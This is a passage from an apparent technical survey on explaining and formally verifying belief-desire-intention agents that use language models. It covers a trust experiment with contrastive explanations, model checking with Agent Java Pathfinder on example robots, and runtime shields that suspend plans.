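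In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) ran a larger experiment. A contrastive explanation answers "why did you do this instead of that?" and leaves out reasons that don't bear on the difference. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation lists six reasons, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out. When the question is why the agent didn't borrow someone else's card, the explanation includes only that it had its own card and preferred to use it.

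Winikoff analysed responses from 104 people. They read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each, and received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. A program generated the explanations from the agent's goals and plans, and a person put them into English.

People trusted the pancake robot and the drone more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. Median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 compared with 3.0 for the robot, and 3.67 compared with 3.17 for the drone. People preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full ones in two, with no clear difference in the others.

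Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who had read the full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who had read no explanation (p = 0.010 and 0.012). Winikoff corrected these p-values for comparing three groups but apparently not for testing six scenarios. With a strict correction for both, neither result would be significant, so the possible harm from full explanations needs another test.

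Trust is also a poor measure of faithfulness. The systems in this experiment behaved correctly, so more trust was a good outcome. The beer robot's false sentence about being "under your daily limit" would probably inspire more trust than the true one about a faulty comparison. An experiment on faithfulness should include agents that make mistakes and count how often the explanation helps people notice them.

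### Which systems measured explanation quality

The table covers the systems and studies in this section.

| Work | Who or what produces the wording | Evidence about explanation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Dennis and Oren | A conventional program | Proofs about the dialogue, and samples; no users |
| Yan and colleagues | A conventional program | Worked examples |
| Winikoff and colleagues | A conventional program | One worked example; no users |
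| Gatti and colleagues | A language model | Two demonstrations |
| Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues | A language model | Length, readability and similarity to the record; no users |
| Wang and colleagues | The researchers, in advance | Ratings by 33 people |
| Winikoff | A person, from a program's output | Survey of 104 people |

Only the last three measured any aspect of explanation quality, and none of them tested a BDI agent that uses a language model. ChatBDI only demonstrated its explanations. The experiments with NatBDI, the plan generator and the Utah agent measured only how well the agents did their tasks. Gatti and colleagues mention no test of explanations in their account of Frering's robot. The closest thing to a test for the simulated child is the helpline counsellors' feedback on seeing the reasoning of the original rule-based version.

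If an agent has a symbolic core, researchers could test whether an explanation is faithful by changing one belief and running the agent again. If the robot brought a beer because the owner was under the limit of ten, as explained, it should refuse when the count is exactly ten. Running the program with ten recorded beers would show that the robot still brings one, so the paraphrase is wrong. The same test would not catch the false belief about the fridge, because that belief did cause the robot's choice. To find that mistake, someone would have to compare the belief with what the owner typed.

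## What could be formally verified in each system

Model checking can cover every run of a program, while even a faithful explanation covers only one decision in one run. Researchers applied model checking to BDI programs long before anyone added language models to them. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) traces this work back to a variant of AgentSpeak(L) that researchers translated into the input language of SPIN, a general-purpose model checker. Dennis and colleagues avoid the translation by running the agent's own program.

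### Running a program in every possible way

Agent Java Pathfinder (AJPF) adapts the Java Pathfinder program checker to BDI agents. It controls the interpreter, written in Java, that runs the agent's program. When the program could continue in several ways, AJPF saves the state, follows one branch, and then returns to follow the others.

Most branches in the search come from the agent's inputs. The analysts replace the sensors and the other agents with a small stand-in that picks a random set of perceptions and messages each time the agent acts. An ordinary run uses one of these sets, but AJPF tries every possible set. If four beliefs can each be present or absent, there are 16 combinations after every action. To limit the search, Dennis and colleagues assume that reasoning takes no time, so inputs change only when the agent acts.

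The analyst writes properties in a logic that combines "always" and "eventually" with operators for the agent's own data:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mathbf{B}_{ag}\,f$ | The agent's beliefs imply $f$ |
| $\mathbf{G}_{ag}\,f$ | $f$ is one of the agent's goals |
| $\mathbf{I}_{ag}\,f$ | $f$ is a goal and the agent has selected a plan for it |
| $\mathbf{A}_{ag}\,f$ | The latest action to change the environment was $f$, by this agent |

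The model checker AJPF works with languages whose interpreters use its toolkit, such as Gwendolen. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends using the two together, partly because AJPF checks programs in advance and so doesn't slow the robot down. ChatBDI's agents run in Jason and the plan generator's agents run in JaKtA, so before verifying them, their developers would have to port the programs to a language AJPF supports or translate them for another model checker.

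### A car that accelerates only when it believes it is safe

In one case study, Dennis and colleagues wrote a Gwendolen agent for a car's cruise control. The agent tries to reach the speed limit, brakes when it gets too close to the car ahead, and takes the driver's use of the pedals into account. Four beliefs can reach it from outside: `safe`, `at_speed_limit`, `driver_accelerates` and `driver_brakes`. The property was

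$$\Box\,(\mathbf{A}_{car}\,\mathit{accelerate}\rightarrow\mathbf{B}_{car}\,\mathit{safe})$$

AJPF proved, for every combination of the four beliefs, that whenever the car accelerates, it believes that it is a safe distance from the car in front. The search included cases where the driver brakes and accelerates at once, which a faulty sensor could report. Dennis and colleagues also proved that a more complex version, which can overtake, changes lane only when it believes that this is safe.

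Neither proof shows that the distance is safe. Dennis and colleagues rely for that on earlier work by Sarah Loos and others, who used a different tool to prove how large a gap the car needs, given its speed, brakes and reaction time. The agent receives only the result of checking the gap against that requirement, as the belief `safe`. If a programmer copied the formula but left out the distance the car covers during its reaction time, AJPF's proof would still be correct. But at 30 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second, the gap would be at least 15 metres too short.

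Model checking can also find errors that testing misses. Dennis and colleagues had already tested a program for satellites flying in formation, in simulation and on a physical test rig. AJPF then found cases the program didn't handle, such as a report of a broken thruster that arrives after the satellite has aborted its manoeuvre. The team added plan rules for these cases.

The satellite check also grew quickly as more failures became possible. With no possible failures, it took 10 seconds and covered 33 states. When any of three thrusters could break, it took an hour and 19 minutes and covered 16,609 states. For another property, the researchers had to limit failures to one thruster because the full version was too large. A modern computer would be faster than their laptop, but each additional yes-or-no input doubles the number of combinations.

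### Proving something about the beer robot

The corresponding property for the beer robot is that it never hands over a beer while it believes that its owner has reached the limit:

$$\Box\,(\mathbf{A}_{robot}\,\mathit{hand\_in(beer)}\rightarrow\neg\,\mathbf{B}_{robot}\,\mathit{too\_much(beer)})$$

Suppose a programmer has corrected the slip in the counting rule, so that `too_much(beer)` holds as soon as today's record contains ten beers. The analyst doesn't have to try every possible record. Any record makes `too_much(beer)` either true or false, so it is enough to let this belief switch on and off at random. With two more inputs, for whether there is beer in the fridge and whether a request has arrived, that makes eight combinations after each action. (Dennis and colleagues used a similar shortcut for the satellites. The agent passes on the names of flight plans without examining them,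 so one placeholder could stand for every name.)

The property fails even though `not too_much(beer)` is in the main rule's context condition, because the interpreter checks the condition only once, when it selects the rule. The robot then has to walk to the fridge and back. Suppose nine beers are on record when it sets off, and on the way it receives a message that the owner has helped himself to one. The robot adds the tenth record and now believes that the limit has been reached, but it still hands over the bottle because the rest of the rule contains no further check. A model checker would return this run as a counterexample.

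The programmer can fix this by giving the handover its own rule:

```
+!hand_over(beer) : not too_much(beer)  // a second check
   <- hand_in(beer).
```

The main rule then uses the subgoal `!hand_over(beer)` instead of the action. The interpreter must also run the check and the action without switching to another intention in between. Gwendolen can do this by locking the intention. If inputs change only when the robot acts, as Dennis and colleagues assume, the robot can no longer hand over a beer while it believes the limit has been reached.

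The formula is also false in a case where the robot has done nothing wrong. By their definition, $\mathbf{A}$ stays true until the next action, and the robot records each beer after handing it over. Just after it records the tenth beer, it believes that the limit has been reached, but its latest action is still the handover. A more careful version applies only once the robot holds that belief and its latest action was not a handover. From then on, it must not hand over a beer until it no longer believes that the limit has been reached.

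### The belief and the beer

Let $\mathit{serve}$ be true at the exact moment of a handover, and let $n$ be the number of beers the owner has actually had today. The property of the repaired program and the one the Department of Health cares about are then:

| | About beliefs | About the world |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | $\Box(\mathit{serve}\rightarrow\neg\mathbf{B}_{robot}\,\mathit{too\_much})$ | $\Box(\mathit{serve}\rightarrow n<10)$ |
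| In words | The robot never serves a beer while it believes the limit has been reached | The robot never serves a beer when the owner has already had ten |
| What a proof requires | The program, checked under all inputs | The same, plus an assumption that the robot notices when the limit has been reached |

The assumption is

$$\Box\,(n\geq 10\rightarrow\mathbf{B}_{robot}\,\mathit{too\_much})$$

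With it, the second property follows from the first. If the robot serves a beer, it doesn't believe that the limit has been reached, so the owner can't have had ten.

Dennis and colleagues use the same kind of argument for a robot that searches a three-by-three grid for a buried person. They use AJPF to prove that the robot either believes it has seen the person or believes it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot finds the person, they have to assume that its sensors and motors work and that the person doesn't move.

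The owner might talk to the robot through a language model that translates his sentences into messages. If these messages can only inform the robot, ask it something or give it a goal, the proof about beliefs covers all of them, including absurd ones. Nobody has to analyse the language model, because the search already covered every change of belief that matters to the property.

This claim is broader than the one about the satellites. There, Dennis and colleagues used the senders' programs to work out which messages were possible, and explicitly excluded corrupted messages and unknown agents. A language model has no such program to read, so the analyst has to allow for every message that the receiving program could treat differently.

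But the proof doesn't cover how a wrong message affects the owner's actual total. Suppose the robot has served nine beers and the owner then takes one himself. He types, "I just had a beer from the fridge", and the language model produces a well-formed record with yesterday's date. The robot still counts nine for today, so when the owner asks for another, it brings him his eleventh.

The property about beliefs held throughout, because the robot never believed that the limit had been reached. The property about the world failed, because the assumption connecting the two was false as soon as the owner had his tenth beer. The model checker had even covered the faulty message, as one of the cases in which `too_much(beer)` stays off. (If the translator had counted the beer twice, the robot would only have refused too early.)

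For a language model, this assumption is at best probable. Dennis and colleagues hope to include probabilities in the proofs, for example by using how often an agent's sensors are right to derive how often it avoids bad states.

### What each arrangement leaves to prove

For each system, the table lists one property that someone could prove without assuming anything about the language model's output. The entries for ChatBDI and the robot with one command are based on the assumption that the agent's rules contain the necessary check.

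| System | What the proof must leave open | A provable property | How useful it would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBDI | Every message from a user | A bidding agent never bids more than the maximum it believes it has | Very, since it limits the harm from any mistranslation |
| Robot with one command | The values in `goto(X,Y)` | The robot never sets off for a place it believes is closed | Very, and the search is small |
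| Simulated child | Which listed intent the model picks | A message with no recognised intent leaves the child's beliefs unchanged | Somewhat, though a wrong label can still change them |
| NatBDI | Every verdict on a context sentence, and every fallback action | The agent gives up after 50 turns of the fallback policy | Slightly, since it only limits wasted effort |
| Plan generator | Every rule added later | The agent performs no action that a programmer hasn't supplied | Slightly, since known actions can do harm in the wrong order |
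| Utah agent | Everything the model writes | No step starts before the beliefs it needs exist | Slightly, since those beliefs can be false |

**ChatBDI.** A proof about the original Jason program doesn't cover the agent that runs after ChatBDI injects its plan rules. But ChatBDI's code is public and injects the same rules every time, so an analyst can add them before running the model checker. This might reveal new problems. For example, a bidding agent that originally never disclosed its maximum price would no longer satisfy that property once it has the rule that reports its beliefs to ChatBDI.

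The agent also has to reject any further `tellHow` messages, or its program can change again after the proof. Rejecting them conflicts with the plan to let users teach agents new rules. Gatti and colleagues want to give a formal semantics to the two procedures that carry messages between users and agents. This would define exactly what happens to a message, but it wouldn't show that the language model had interpreted the user's meaning correctly.

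**The simulated child.** This program has a closed list of intents but many possible states. If its 17 beliefs change only in steps of 0.1, they have $11^{17}$, or about $5\times10^{17}$, possible combinations. The rules probably reach only a small fraction of these, but a model checker might still need a coarser description of the state, such as which thresholds each belief has crossed. Model checking could help the designers find out, for instance, whether a trainee who has rushed a phase can always still bring the conversation to a good end.

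**NatBDI.** Natural language inference has no exact definition, so a proof has to allow for the classifier returning either verdict on any pair of sentences. Any rule for the current goal might then apply or not, whatever the agent believes. An analyst can still prove that the agent never follows a rule unless the classifier has accepted all of the rule's context sentences. This follows from how the interpreter works and doesn't show that the classifier was right.

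An analyst who can list every sentence the environment may produce can avoid this problem. The classifier is a fixed function, so the analyst can run it in advance on every pair of belief and context sentence and give the model checker a table of the verdicts. For 1,000 possible beliefs and 60 context sentences, the table would hold 60,000 verdicts, which is manageable. The rules would then have an exact meaning again, but only for those sentences and that version of the classifier. This might work for a simulation like ScienceWorld, but nobody could list everything a person might type.

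To prove that the agent never uses the blast furnace, the developer would have to remove that action from the fallback policy's options as well as from the rules.

The plan generator can produce rules that combine the agent's actions in any order and under any conditions. Those actions include `generate_plan`, so a generated rule can call for more rules. Without a cap on these calls, nobody can prove that the agent will ever stop making them.

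Developers could generate the rules before deployment, prove properties of the complete library, and then switch the generator off. They would get an ordinary verified program, but it could no longer adapt to surprises, which was the generator's purpose. Alternatively, the agent could run a model checker on each new rule before accepting it. Dennis and colleagues had much earlier suggested something similar for agents that exchange or learn plans. A ten-second check would be tolerable because the language model already takes several seconds to reply, but a check lasting an hour and 19 minutes would be too slow.

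**The Utah agent.** Only the loop is fixed, so a proof can cover properties such as the order of the steps and the maximum number of new plans. The agent that mistook the speed of light for a marathon pace could still satisfy all such properties. The language model can also run commands while it carries out a step, and nothing in the loop prevents it from deleting a file. The place to look for a guarantee against deletion is the restricted environment where the commands run.

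### Has anyone done it?

The papers on ChatBDI, NatBDI and the plan generator report no proof, and the Utah agent's "verification" consists of runtime checks. None of these well-documented systems is a verified hybrid of a BDI agent and a language model, though one may exist elsewhere.

Most of the designers were aiming for ease of use or, like Ciatto and colleagues, flexibility, so the lack of a proof doesn't contradict their claims. Gatti and colleagues do write that Frering's robot uses BDI agents for "verifiable reasoning", which is fair if it means that someone could attempt a proof about the Jason part.

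Other researchers have applied formal methods to language-model agents that have no BDI interpreter. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), a language model translates a plan from English into a formal model and also writes the properties to check. A conventional model checker, NuSMV, then searches the model for violations of those properties. If the language model leaves a dangerous step out of the translation, NuSMV can correctly find no violations in a model that differs from the plan the agent will carry out.

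*Soteria* (2026) instead represents plans in a form that allows branching and nested plans, verifies them before execution, and enforces the specifications while the agent runs. Its authors say that no earlier work combines all of these. The approach is appealing for generated BDI rules because an interpreter can already execute them, so no language model would have to translate them for the checker.

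Scale is still a problem. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), none of the studies it includes applied model checking to realistic long tasks, such as software repairs that may take hundreds of actions.

### Stopping a plan while it runs

If a complete proof takes too much work or the plan library keeps changing, developers can monitor the agent and intervene. Angelo Ferrando, who co-designed ChatBDI, and Rafael Cardoso, who co-designed NatBDI, developed two kinds of monitor for ordinary BDI agents, described in *Reliable Intention Selection in BDI Agents with Recovery Shields* (2025). A safety shield detects violations of a property that the programmer has attached to a plan rule. A recovery shield determines when a suspended plan may continue.

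The process works like this:

1. When the agent selects the rule, the program starts recording every addition and removal of a belief or goal, including changes caused by other plans and other agents.
2. Before each step of the rule, it checks whether the recorded history satisfies the property.
3. If not, it suspends the intention. Under the researchers' earlier method, the plan would have failed at this point.
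4. If the cause came from outside the plan, the program writes a recovery condition that requires each offending change to be reversed. For example, if a new belief caused the violation, the agent must lose that belief.
5. Once the condition holds, the plan continues.

Such a shield could prevent the beer robot's late handover. The programmer would need to store an explicit belief, say `limit_reached`, because the monitor detects changes to stored beliefs but not conclusions like `too_much(beer)`. If this belief appeared while the robot was at the fridge, the shield would stop the plan before the handover. The recovery condition would let the robot deliver the beer once the belief disappeared, perhaps after midnight. The shield wouldn't help with the misdated record, because `limit_reached` would never appear.

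Ferrando and Cardoso demonstrate their method with an assistant that books a dentist's appointment for 15:00. The property is that this time must not become blocked while the plan runs. The user asks for the booking and, a second later, reports that the time is blocked because a friend has suggested going to the cinema. The shield suspends the plan. When the friend cancels and the user unblocks the time, the plan resumes and the assistant announces that the booking was successful.

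In the printed code, the shield delays only the assistant's announcement. The assistant first sends the request to the dentist, so by the time the user blocks 15:00, the dentist already has it and will confirm it. If the friend hadn't cancelled, the user would have had a dentist's appointment during the film. Ferrando and Cardoso monitor beliefs and goals instead of actions because actions are often irreversible and recovery depends on the domain. That is a good reason, but irreversible actions also have the greatest need for a check beforehand.

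Ferrando and Cardoso say that the recovery condition is meant to make the recorded history satisfy the property again. This is impossible in the dentist example, because once the history contains an event that must never occur, no later event can remove it. Their formal rules keep the old history when the plan resumes, so the property would still be violated and the shield should stop the plan again. The plan does finish in their demonstration, so the prototype presumably handles this differently. The method can restore the agent's current beliefs, which is enough for this booking because the time is free again.

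In practice, the guarantee is that if the monitor detects a violation, the protected plan should take no further steps until the changes that caused the violation have been reversed. This is narrower than a proof about every run, and it depends on the agent observing every relevant event. Ferrando and Cardoso omit the proofs for lack of space. They also say that a suitable recovery condition may not exist, in which case the plan could stay suspended indefinitely.

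A shield doesn't require a search through all possible inputs, so it could also protect rules added while the agent is running. The prototype can't do this yet, because a script adds the checks to the source code before the agent runs. A rule that a language model writes later, or that arrives through `tellHow`, would have no checks. The plan generator would have to attach a shield to each new rule, and a person would still have to decide what property the shield should enforce.
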